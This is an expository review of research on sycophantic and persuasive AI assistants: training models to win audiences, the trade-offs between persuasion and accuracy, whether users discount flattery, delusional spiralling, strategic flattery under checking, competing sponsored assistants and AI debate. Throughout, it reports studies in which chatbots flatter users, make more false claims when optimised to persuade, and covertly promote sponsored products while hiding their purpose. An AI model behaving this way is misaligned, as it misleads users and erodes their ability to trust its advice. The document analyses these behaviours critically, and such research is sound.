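The model has only one company and leaves out flattery, so it can't show whether advertising would start a race. It does include a reason for restraint, because advertising makes an assistant less useful if people stop trusting its recommendations or tell it less about themselves. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27 percent said they would be less willing to use personalisation if the assistant carried advertising. OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If users came to doubt that, flattery might damage their trust more than it did before, because they could suspect the assistant of flattering them to sell them something.

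### Training models to win over an audience

The public record contains only one well-documented change of course by one company. Experiments can show what happens when developers deliberately train models to beat a competitor. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each text, they were given a factual source, such as the product description, and told to stick to the truth.

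GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages and chose one. In the first training method, a model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to them. In the second, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on both messages. El and Zou then tested the trained models on products, candidates and news stories that they hadn't used in training.

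In the table, a gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 percent of contests against the untrained version. GPT-4o judged which messages contained false claims. Cells with two figures show results for the first and second training methods, in that order.

| Task and model | Gain over untrained model, in points | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
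| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 / 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% / 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 / 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% / 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 / 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% / 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 / 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 / 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% / 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. Some were minor, such as describing a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Others could matter more, such as a post that put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the news report said at least 78. Populist language in the campaign statements also rose, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to about 25 percent for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the social media posts rose slightly but stayed below 2 percent.

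The study's best-known figure is a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media. Qwen went from making false claims in about 17 of every 1,000 posts to about 48. That is a real deterioration, though most posts still contained no false claims. Some of the other headline figures combine results from different models. The summary reports a 4.9 percent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 percent more disinformation, but the gain came from Llama with the second training method and the disinformation increase came from Qwen with the first.

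Two rows don't fit the idea that models win by giving up honesty. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more successful. Llama's social media posts became both more successful and more accurate, with false claims falling from 7.8 to 5.5 percent under the second method. Training to please an audience can evidently make a model less truthful without making it much more competitive, and it can also improve both.

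El and Zou also set the two trained versions of each model against each other. These contests were much closer. The second method beat the first by an average of 0.19 points in sales, 1.16 in elections and 1.55 on social media. In Llama's campaign statements, for example, the version from the second method gained 4.9 points against the untrained model but only 1.6 against the other trained version. Both trained versions made false claims in 6.4 percent of their statements, compared with 5.1 percent before training. Each model writes its message without seeing its opponent's, so a closer contest does not remove the false claims.

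This resembles the detergent example, except that it also harms the audience. A campaign that trained its model would gain a few points while its opponent did nothing, then lose most of them once the opponent trained too. Voters would then read about 13 more false statements per 1,000 from each side. The near-tie is partly to be expected, because both versions started from the same model and learned from the same audience. Companies with different models and data might end up further apart. Even with the same starting model and audience, Qwen's second version beat its first by 3.6 points on social media.

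The competitive gains were replicated more consistently than the rise in false claims. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models again beat the untrained ones, by similar or larger margins. Misleading sales pitches and populist language increased again, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average. On social media, disinformation fell for three of the four trained versions and rose by 77 percent for the fourth.

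In sales, real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the untrained model's, picking them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't receive the products, so they couldn't check whether, for example, a watch case described as silicone really was. Actual customers can return a product or leave a bad review, which gives a seller a reason to be accurate that the simulated audience could not. A false claim can also do more damage to an assistant that talks with the same person for months than to a single advertisement, provided that the person finds out.

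### More persuasive and less accurate

In El and Zou's study, models competed to have their message chosen over another. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off when models tried to change people's minds in conversation. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Another AI model checked more than 466,000 factual claims from these conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims.

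Models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with real or apparent facts and evidence. Telling them to do this shifted people's views by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62 percent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other instructions.

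Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. They used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts by an open Llama model at each turn. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. When they instead trained the models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points but the models were no more persuasive.

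Accuracy also fell after a change OpenAI made itself. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The March version was probably the one OpenAI restored when it withdrew the sycophantic update in April. OpenAI hadn't said it was trying to make the model more persuasive, and the experiment can't show which part of the training had this effect.

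False claims seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the study, the number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and false claims added nothing to that prediction. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The average was between five and six claims, with 16 percent inaccurate. Someone talking to the most persuasive AI would therefore hear six or seven false claims instead of about one.

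These participants didn't choose their assistant or decide whether to keep it, so the study doesn't show whether persuasive assistants attract or keep users. It is more relevant to a company that sells influence, for example by recommending sponsors' products, than to one that only wants people to come back. Even a company that sells influence may not need to be dishonest to compete. If false claims don't make its assistant more persuasive, it could remove them without falling behind its rivals. But it would have to pay to check the assistant's claims, and it would have no reason to do so if it tested the assistant only on how many minds it changed or sales it made.

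## Whether users correct for an assistant's flattery

Users could cancel out flattery from AI assistants by discounting, which means correcting for the slant they expect in what an assistant says. Regular guests at a restaurant do this with a waiter who calls every dish excellent. They know he would praise any dish, so they ignore him and order what they would have ordered anyway. If users do the same with assistants, every company might go on flattering them without changing what anyone believes.

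Correcting for an assistant's flattery would spare users the effects of bad advice, but not harms that don't depend on believing the assistant, such as lost sleep or growing impatience with friends.

### Opposite leanings before and after a chat

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which a more flattering chatbot attracted no extra users, also tested whether ordinary flattery distorts decisions. Each participant faced ten of 30 decision tasks and first said which way they were leaning, for instance towards giving a stranger a little or a lot. For some tasks they then talked to the ordinary or the more flattering chatbot before deciding, and for others they decided without a chat.

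The ordinary chatbot brought the two camps closer together, although it gave each side more arguments for its leaning than against it. Without a chat, their choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average, and the chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations. If flattery pushes people further in the direction they were already going, the gap should have grown. Both camps moved by about the same amount. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the only widening that came close to statistical significance was in how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. The pattern for moral questions and matters of taste was not significantly different from the pattern for questions with a correct answer.

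Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive the camps apart. Only one in ten expected the camps to move together by as much as they did. The survey had just asked the researchers how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have drawn their attention to the danger.

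The more flattering version removed most of the effect. The camps were 0.03 standard deviations closer than without a chat, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. So participants responded to the extra flattery, but it offset what they gained from the conversation without pushing them further apart.

They seem to have gained information. A chatbot that offers three arguments for someone's plan and two against it may still mention something they had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after an ordinary chat. The camps also converged more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts, and less when more of its arguments supported the person's leaning. Longer chats made no difference. There was also no sign that supportive arguments made people more receptive to critical ones, which is a common defence of gentle flattery.

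The results for confidence are less reassuring. On questions without a correct answer, an ordinary chat made people 0.13 standard deviations more certain that they had chosen well, and a chat with the more flattering version made them 0.20 more certain, even though that version stated fewer facts.

### Subtracting the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their main result with a small model of discounting. An AI has some evidence about the best decision, which we can write as a number s. It reports this evidence with a slant β towards the user's leaning, so someone who leans up receives the message s + β and someone who leans down receives s − β. Each user subtracts the slant they expect, b, and takes a weighted average of the result and their own initial belief, giving the AI a weight of w. If two users with opposite leanings start a distance G apart, the gap between them changes by

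w[2(β − b) − G].

The unexpected part of the slant, β − b, counts twice because it pushes the two users in opposite directions.

Suppose one user starts at +1 and the other at −1, the AI's evidence points to 0, and both users give the AI a weight of 0.5.

| Slant users expect | Actual slant | What the user at +1 takes the evidence to be | Final beliefs | Gap (2 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
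| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.75 and −0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 and −1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 and −0.25 | 0.5 |

Flattery cancels out completely when both users expect it. Each user corrects for the slant and recovers the evidence, so the result is exactly the same as when both expect honesty and get it. If they don't expect the slant, a slant of 0.5 means the gap between their views closes only half as far, and a slant of 1 keeps it from closing at all. A larger unexpected slant would widen the gap.

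The experiment fits this account but doesn't prove it, since the gap also narrows when users miss a moderate slant completely. In the model, participants would make the observed final choices whether they fully corrected for the flattery and gave the AI a weight of about 0.21, or gave it twice that weight and overlooked a slant of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

Better evidence that users discount flattery comes from comparing participants by how often they used AI. Those who used AI tools at least weekly converged more after an ordinary chat than those who used them less, as one would expect if regular users had learned how much praise to ignore. But regular users also found the chats more useful, so they may have converged more because they gave the AI more weight.

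The results for the more flattering chatbot are harder to explain that way. People who already used AI for personal advice still came 0.12 standard deviations closer together after talking to it, while those who didn't moved 0.08 apart. In the model, giving the AI more weight makes a movement larger but can't reverse it, whereas expecting more flattery can reverse it. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, although the 0.08 movement apart is not significant on its own.

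Users can learn less from an assistant that flatters them even when they correct for the flattery. They can subtract its average slant, but if it flatters heavily on some days and lightly on others, they can't tell how much to subtract today. They then do best to give its answers less weight. Suppose a user's own uncertainty and the error in the AI's evidence each have a variance of 1, which gives the AI a weight of a half. If the slant also varies with a variance of 1, the weight falls to a third. Users' beliefs are still unbiased on average.

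### Why an honest assistant can sound harsh

The last row of the table describes an honest assistant whose users expect flattery. They correct for a slant that isn't there and mistake a neutral answer for a critical one. The mistake brings the two users in this example closer together, but that isn't necessarily an improvement, because the same mistake can just as easily lead someone away from the truth.

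Suppose a user rates their good plan for a café at +1, and the evidence supports that rating. An honest assistant also reports +1, but the user subtracts the usual 0.5 for flattery, and their confidence falls from +1 to +0.75. The assistant would have to report +1.5 to convey the correct rating. Job references have the same problem in places where every referee exaggerates, because a competent applicant can lose the job when a referee truthfully calls them "competent".

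If only one company stops flattering, it is therefore like Stützel's spectator who sits down while everyone else is standing. If all assistants became honest and users knew it, users would learn just as much as before without having to correct for flattery. Until then, the company's honest answers sound like disapproval to users who expect flattery. That may be one reason Naveed and Fain's participants found the objective version of a chatbot less respectful than the others.

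The trap depends on users discounting every brand's praise by the same amount. Someone who learns that one assistant rarely praises anything can adjust their expectations of it, which makes its praise informative again. They could learn this quickly if the assistant criticises their prose in the first week, but it may take years with business plans.

### A hundred rounds on the same question

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* seems to contradict this fairly hopeful picture. Kartik Chandra and his colleagues simulated an ideal Bayesian, a user who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, and found that even this user can become almost certain of something false.

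The simulated user starts with no idea whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round, the user voices one of the two views, more often the one that seems more likely at that point. The chatbot has two facts to choose from, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth. When it is impartial, it reports one at random. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the view the user just voiced, and makes something up if neither fact supports it. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted the conversations in which the user at some point became at least 99 percent sure of the false answer.

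A user who believes the chatbot is impartial goes from 50 to 60 percent confidence after one supporting fact. That makes them more likely to voice the same view in the next round and to receive more support for it. After hearing twelve more facts for one side than the other, they are over 99 percent sure. Half of these conversations lead to false certainty if every answer is sycophantic, and even if only one answer in ten is, false certainty is significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that invents facts at random does less damage, since its errors don't depend on the user's opinions.

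Chandra and his colleagues tested two remedies. The first barred the chatbot from inventing facts but let it choose which fact to report. This helped, but false certainty still became more common as sycophancy increased. Suppose vaccines are safe, the user has said they are dangerous, and 40 percent of facts support the user. A chatbot that can choose between two facts will have at least one that supports the user 64 percent of the time.

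The second remedy was to make users aware of how the chatbot picks its answers. An informed user starts with no fixed view of how often it flatters and estimates this during the conversation. False certainty then occurs in at most about 1.5 percent of conversations, though it is still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 percent of answers are sycophantic. Above 50 percent, the rate falls because users notice the flattery and stop listening, so they avoid false certainty but also learn little about vaccines.

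With both remedies in place, the truthful chatbot misled users who knew about the flattery more often than the chatbot that made things up did. Flattery is harder to detect in carefully chosen facts than in invented ones.

Even a perfect reasoner will sometimes reach false certainty, because people who are 99 percent sure should be wrong about once in a hundred times. By probability theory, a user who starts from even odds and correctly understands how the chatbot works will reach false certainty in at most about 1 percent of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user thought possible. The simulated user who is deluded half the time misunderstands how the chatbot works, while a user who understands it correctly is nearly always safe. As Chandra and his colleagues point out, a small increase in risk can still affect many people when a product has a billion users. However,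 few of those users will spend 100 rounds on one question without consulting anyone else.

### What the two models assume

Conlon and Schwardmann's model and the simulations differ most in what users know. In the model, users know the average slant before they begin, perhaps from years of using similar products. In the simulations, they either know nothing about it or have to infer it from the conversation they are trying to learn from.

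Conversation length also matters. Participants in the choice experiment had one short chat about each decision, then moved to a new topic, so a flattering answer had little chance to shape the next question. The two studies also measure different things. An average movement of 0.22 standard deviations towards the other camp does not rule out a disaster for one person in a thousand, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

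Whether users can correct for flattery may depend most on its form. If a chatbot simply adds 0.5 to the evidence, the user can remove the slant by subtracting 0.5. But if it picks one fact and leaves out another, the user can't recover the missing fact this way. Suppose a user says that vaccines are dangerous, and knows that the chatbot always reports the more agreeable of two true facts. A supporting fact should raise their confidence from 50 to only 57 percent, instead of the 60 percent it would justify if the chatbot hadn't selected it. A contrary fact should count for more than usual and make them 69 percent confident that vaccines are safe, because the chatbot would report it only if both facts were contrary. Even after correcting properly, the user has less information than they would from seeing both facts.

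Real people seem to correct much less for selected evidence. In the experiment on hidden number rules in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people working with an ordinary chatbot became 5 points more confident in their guesses over three rounds, on a 100-point scale, though few found the rule. Those who saw random examples lost 57 points of confidence, as they should have, because the examples kept refuting their guesses. People working with the chatbot had no other source of new examples, whereas participants in the decision tasks had a full description of the problem and the chatbot could add useful facts.

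The same paper shows why averages can hide this kind of harm. If everyone receives examples that fit their own guess and takes them for independent evidence, each person becomes more certain of that guess, but the mix of guesses in the population stays the same on average. A survey of these guesses would therefore show no effect from the chatbot.

Knowing about sycophancy doesn't guarantee that people correct for it. Chandra and his colleagues report that one man who came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, but kept spiralling. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had read a warning trusted a flattering chatbot less, but followed its view of their quarrels about as much as people who hadn't.

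### Checking only the surprising answers

Users can also protect themselves by checking answers against other sources. But Cheng and Reshidi show that the way users check can make flattery profitable, even if nobody enjoys it and the company earns nothing from agreement itself.

In the model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is at, say, mathematics, and wants users to think it is equally reliable on their own questions. Users know how the company has set the AI to turn evidence into answers, but not whether the AI is as reliable on their topic as the company advertises.

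A user might expect a new kitchen to cost $20,000 when the AI's evidence points to $30,000. With the numbers from one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, an AI as reliable as advertised would give its evidence 97 percent of the weight and answer $29,700. On this topic the evidence deserves only 30 percent, so the honest answer is $23,000. A more reliable AI gives answers further from the user's expectation, so the company does best to exaggerate. If nobody checks, it should have the AI say about $25,400. If users check a quarter of all answers, whatever their content, the company's best answer falls to about $23,600. The company still benefits from some exaggeration even if users check every answer.

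Most people, however, are more likely to check an answer when it surprises them. Suppose users hardly ever check answers close to what they expected, and check up to a quarter of the surprising ones. In the same example, the company now does best by pulling about 85 percent of answers closer to the user's expectation than the evidence warrants. A small shift towards that expectation adds very little error but makes users noticeably less likely to check, and a check could expose how weak the AI is on the topic. The remaining answers are so surprising that users would check them at nearly the full rate anyway, so the company still exaggerates those.

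Bolder advertising makes the flattery worse, because a check becomes more damaging when the AI is supposed to be more reliable. The flattery fades if the AI is nearly as good as advertised, or if it knows almost nothing about the topic, since honest answers would then sit close to what users expected and reveal how little it knows. No pattern of checking makes complete honesty the company's best policy.

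Users can't fully undo this flattery by discounting the answers, even though they know the company's policy, because they don't know which AI is answering. An answer of $23,000 might come from a good AI with modest evidence or a weaker one with strong evidence, and the right correction is different for each. If users knew the weaker AI was answering, they could work back from each answer to the honest estimate, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's model.

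To discount flattery, users have to be more suspicious when an assistant agrees with them, but the habit of checking answers that surprise them makes them less suspicious of agreement. The habit can still make sense for an individual. Cheng and Reshidi give the example of someone who is blamed for an error only if it led them to depart from the status quo, such as an accountant who changes how a firm has always treated an expense. But the company sets one policy for all users, so each user's reasonable way of saving effort increases the flattery they all receive. This result is theoretical, and Cheng and Reshidi assume users' checking habits instead of measuring them.

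### Whom discounting protects

People who use the same assistant regularly, ask it limited questions and have other sources of information can probably correct for its flattery. They know its usual tone, and they can ignore the compliments and still get something useful from its answers. A programmer who has seen a chatbot praise broken code is unlikely to be fooled when it next praises a question.

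New users have no such experience, and regular users can suddenly lose their protection when an assistant changes. When OpenAI released a more flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, people who had learned to discount the old level of praise discounted the new level too little. In the model, a company that increases its flattery influences users until they adjust. After that, the extra flattery has no effect on their beliefs, but the company can't simply remove it, because its honest answers would sound even harsher than they did before the increase.

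Discounting is least reliable for someone who returns to one worrying question night after night, particularly if they have stopped talking to other people about it. It also gives limited protection to the person with the café plan if the assistant mentions only true facts that favour the plan, such as the busy street and the popular bakery next door. The would-be owner can discount the word "excellent", but they still won't know that the rent is about to double.

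## When rival persuaders pull in different directions

The most hopeful argument for competition between persuasive assistants is that a rival with something else to sell may tell users a fact that the first assistant left out, which they couldn't recover on their own. For example, a second assistant could tell the would-be café owner that the rent is about to double, if its maker had a reason to want them to know.

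Competition can correct an opposed bias, where rival assistants slant their answers in different directions, as when each favours its own sponsor's product. When all the assistants slant the same way, for example towards longer conversations, they have a shared bias, and users can't get rid of it by comparing assistants or averaging their answers.

### What one drug maker hides, another reveals

Economists study such situations with a model called Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A persuader knows something that the listener doesn't, and commits in advance to a rule for what to say. The listener knows the rule and draws the right conclusion from every message. The persuader can still gain by choosing which cases get the same message.

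Suppose drug A is better for 30 of a doctor's 100 patients and drug B is better for the other 70, but the doctor can't tell which patients are which. Without advice, the doctor's best choice is to prescribe B to everyone, which is right for 70 patients. The maker of A then supplies an assistant that recommends A for the 30 patients who need it and for 29 of the others. A patient for whom it recommends A is still slightly more likely than not to do better on A, so the doctor follows the recommendation even knowing that the advice is slanted. The maker of A sells 59 prescriptions, almost twice as many as with an honest assistant. The doctor gets 71 right, one more than without advice.

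If the maker of B supplies an assistant too, it can win back the 29 patients by identifying them to the doctor. A's assistant likewise prevents B's maker from hiding the 30 patients who need A. Each company reveals what the other would like to hide, so the doctor gets all 100 prescriptions right even if neither company cares about the patients.

Gentzkow and Kamenica extended the model to several persuaders in 2016, and *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work. If each persuader can reveal everything, complete honesty is a stable outcome, because a listener whom one persuader stops informing still learns everything from the others. But other outcomes may also be stable. Ravindran and Cui (2020) showed that persuaders with directly opposed interests reveal everything in every stable outcome, under a condition that can hold only if each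 possible state of the world calls for a different action. The two-drug example meets this requirement, but many medical decisions don't, because different facts about a patient can lead to the same prescription.

### When slants average out

Collina and colleagues work with a condition that covers many more decisions. The user's interests must be a weighted average of the companies' aims, at least approximately. Let u(a, y) be the user's benefit from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be company i's benefit. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

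|Σwᵢ·Uᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

The number ε measures how far the best weighted average of the companies' goals is from the user's goals. No single company has to share the user's goals.

Their example is a doctor who consults assistants from several drug companies. Each company wants patients to get well but also wants to sell its drug. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the right drug gives a patient a benefit of 10 and the wrong drug gives 6. Each company's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 5 if the doctor prescribes its drug.

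| Patient and prescription | Patient's benefit | Value to maker of A | Value to maker of B | Average of the two makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does better on A, gets A | 10 | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Does better on A, gets B | 6 | 6 | 11 | 8.5 |
| Does better on B, gets A | 6 | 11 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Does better on B, gets B | 10 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |

Each company wants every patient on its own drug, because it values a wrong prescription for that drug at 11 and a correct prescription for its rival's at 10. But for every prescription, the average of the two companies' values is exactly 2.5 above the patient's benefit, so ε is zero.

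To see why this helps the doctor, suppose that 20 patients who would do better on B are getting A. If B's assistant revealed the truth, B's maker would gain 9 for each of these patients and A's maker would lose 1. The two companies' average gain is 4, the same as each patient's gain. So whenever patients would benefit from the truth, at least one company profits by telling it, and the doctor's avoidable mistakes can't last. The doctor doesn't have to know the weights or calculate any average.

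Slants of unequal strength can also balance. If A's maker adds 5 for its own drug and B's maker adds 2, weighting A's maker 2/7 and B's maker 5/7 balances them.

Collina and colleagues prove three main results about what users get in equilibrium. One covers cases where a perfectly aligned assistant could show the user which action is best. In those cases, a user who consults all the misaligned assistants and correctly interprets everything they say does at most 2ε worse than with the perfectly aligned one.

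Another result allows for a user who sometimes makes mistakes. The user tells every assistant their honest estimate of each option and usually picks the one that looks best, for example choosing an option worth 0.7 over one worth 0.5 about 88 percent of the time. They still come close to the best possible outcome if their information overlaps enough with the assistants'. But the guarantee is very loose. For a choice between two options, the formulas would require about 60 trillion rounds of conversation to keep the error in the user's estimates below 0.1 with 90 percent probability. That is a worst case, and real conversations could need far fewer rounds.

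The remaining result covers a user who evaluates all the assistants and then uses only the best one, as an employer might before signing a contract. This user also gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned assistant would provide, even if the aligned assistant couldn't have shown them the best action. If the chosen assistant recommends drug A too often, drug B's maker can offer more honest advice, win the contract and move some patients to B.

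To test their condition, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios under one instruction, which stood in for a person's values, and under 100 rewordings of it. The best weighted average of the reworded versions had about half the squared error of the best single version. With film ratings, judged against real viewers' average scores, the error fell by more than 70 percent. An unweighted average of the film ratings did worse than the best single version, so users can't expect to find the truth by giving several answers equal weight.

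Rewording an instruction produces errors in many directions, and such errors are the easiest to average out. None of the models in these tests had a commercial goal, so the tests can't show what happens when all of them have the same one.

### A slant that every assistant shares

Even the drug companies' slants cancel only for choices between their drugs. Suppose some patients get a benefit of 10 from taking no drug and 8 from taking either drug. Each company values no prescription at 10, a prescription for its own drug at 13 and one for its rival's at 8. If the doctor gives half of these patients A and the other half B, each company gets 10.5 per patient on average. That is more than the 10 it would get if the doctor prescribed nothing, so neither company has a reason to let its assistant mention that these patients do better without a drug.

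The problem is worse when the companies have the same slant. At midnight, a user who can't sleep asks two assistants about a worry. The user can go to bed after the first answers or keep talking to both assistants for another hour. The extra hour leaves the user worse off, but each company adds 5 for the longer conversation.

| What the user does | User's benefit | Value to company 1 | Value to company 2 | Any weighted average |
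|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to bed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Talks for another hour | 6 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

No weighting removes this bias, because both companies rank talking above sleep by the same amount. The smallest possible ε is 2.5, so the first theorem guarantees the user a benefit of only 10 − 5 = 5. That is less than the 6 the user would get by staying up, so the guarantee is useless here. Adding ten more companies with the same interest would not change this.

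Competing assistants can still give honest advice. If both tell the user to go to bed, neither company can keep the user up by having its own assistant say nothing. But if both encourage the user to keep going, neither company gains by changing its own assistant's advice. Both also earn more than they would with honest assistants, so competition doesn't move them from the bad outcome to the good one.

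The same company can have both kinds of bias. It would gladly let its assistant tell users that a rival's app is wasting their evenings, because it might win those evenings. In business stealing like this, the companies' interests are opposed. But if users divide their evenings between the two apps, both companies lose when users go to bed early, so they share an interest in market expansion.

For any one user, flattery is also a shared bias, because all the leading assistants flatter their users. People with opposite plans get opposite advice, but each hears support for their own plan whichever assistant they ask. The café owner who asks a second assistant may well get its approval too.

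That second yes can do harm if the user takes it for independent confirmation. Suppose the café plan is equally likely to be good or bad, and two honest assistants each independently judge such plans correctly 70 percent of the time. If both approve, the user can be 84 percent confident that the plan is good, but if both would have approved any plan, the user's confidence should stay at 50 percent. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI models at once, also considers the pressure people may feel to conform to the panel.

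### Whether a flattered user can pick the best assistant

Real companies have a reason to be honest that the theorems leave out. In the model by Collina and colleagues, a company cares what the user does but not whose assistant they use. Real companies earn money from being chosen, so one of them could win customers by dropping a slant that all its rivals share. For example, if every other assistant encourages users to stay up late, one that suggests going to bed at midnight might attract people who are tired of losing sleep.

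This works only if users choose the assistant that does them the most good. Suppose an honest assistant is worth 10 to a user, and a flattering one is worth 7 but feels like 11 because the flattery is pleasant. The user picks the flattering assistant, and the company with the honest one loses the user even though competition was supposed to reward it. Flattery then affects which assistant the user chooses as well as the advice they get.

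People can also notice flattery and trust the flatterer anyway. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to decide on a donation, some of them after discussing it with a chatbot or another person. Participants rated the chatbots as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. The higher trust may have been partly deserved, since the chatbots offered more facts and more often gave reasons for their recommendations. Neither kind of advice changed the donations, so the study doesn't show that this trust did any harm.

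People find it hard to judge accuracy during a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of political persuasion, found that the share of false claims people were told was almost unrelated to whether they thought their conversation partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

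An employer is better able than most individual users to pick an assistant, because it can test assistants on questions it already knows the answers to. The theorem about picking one assistant is therefore probably a better description of a hospital buying software than of a lonely person choosing a companion.

### Hearing one side or both

Opposed persuaders can counteract each other only if the same person hears both. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a single persuader in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They secretly marked a random fifth of the titles in a large catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from it. When a search engine placed sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 percent of readers chose one, about as many as would by chance. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2 percent did.

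Telling readers about the promotion barely helped. When they saw a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5 percent chose a promoted book, and the difference from the unlabeled version could be due to chance. Without the label, only 22 percent of readers noticed bias in the persuasive chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose, 15 percent noticed and 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book.

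A rival assistant with other sponsors might have offset much of this effect, but readers who notice no slant have little reason to consult one. It is unclear whether readers were harmed. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in exchange for the book, between 30 and 39 percent of each group kept it, with no significant difference between those who had used the persuasive chatbot and those who hadn't. Readers may have ended up with a book they liked just as much, but the sponsor's competitors clearly lost sales.

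In experiments on AI debate, two AI systems try to persuade the same person of opposite answers, and the person decides which is right. Researchers developed the method to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested it in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* with 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Both studies compared debate with a single AI advocate, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

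| Study | What people heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two opposed advocates | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One advocate | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two opposed advocates | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Accuracy rose when people heard both advocates, so the two did not merely cancel each other out, and people must have learned something from hearing both. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, a single advocate arguing for the truth corrected three quarters of the people who had started out wrong, but one arguing for a falsehood misled half of those who had started out right.

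After the debate, more than four in ten people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues still chose the wrong answer. When the researchers asked about a related claim instead of the one under debate, accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which was not a significant improvement. For the sceptics in the COVID-19 study, the advantage of debate over a single advocate was also too small to be sure of.

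The conditions were unusually favourable to the truth. One side always had the right answer, both used the same model, and both had equal time to reply. Carro and colleagues had to instruct the debaters to keep to their assigned positions, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have ended up agreeing. Opponents may be less evenly matched elsewhere. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively when the side they are assigned matches their own beliefs. There seems to be no comparable experiment in which the two assistants have rival sponsors or compete to keep the user.

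Outside an experiment, people may choose to hear only the side they already favour. In a study of the 2024 US presidential election, each participant talked to one chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that both chatbots moved the other candidate's supporters towards their own candidate, one by almost four points and the other by just over two. But a chatbot that agreed with its user strengthened the user's existing view. If Harris supporters talk only to the pro-Harris chatbot and Trump supporters only to the pro-Trump one, the average opinion may barely change while the two groups move further apart.

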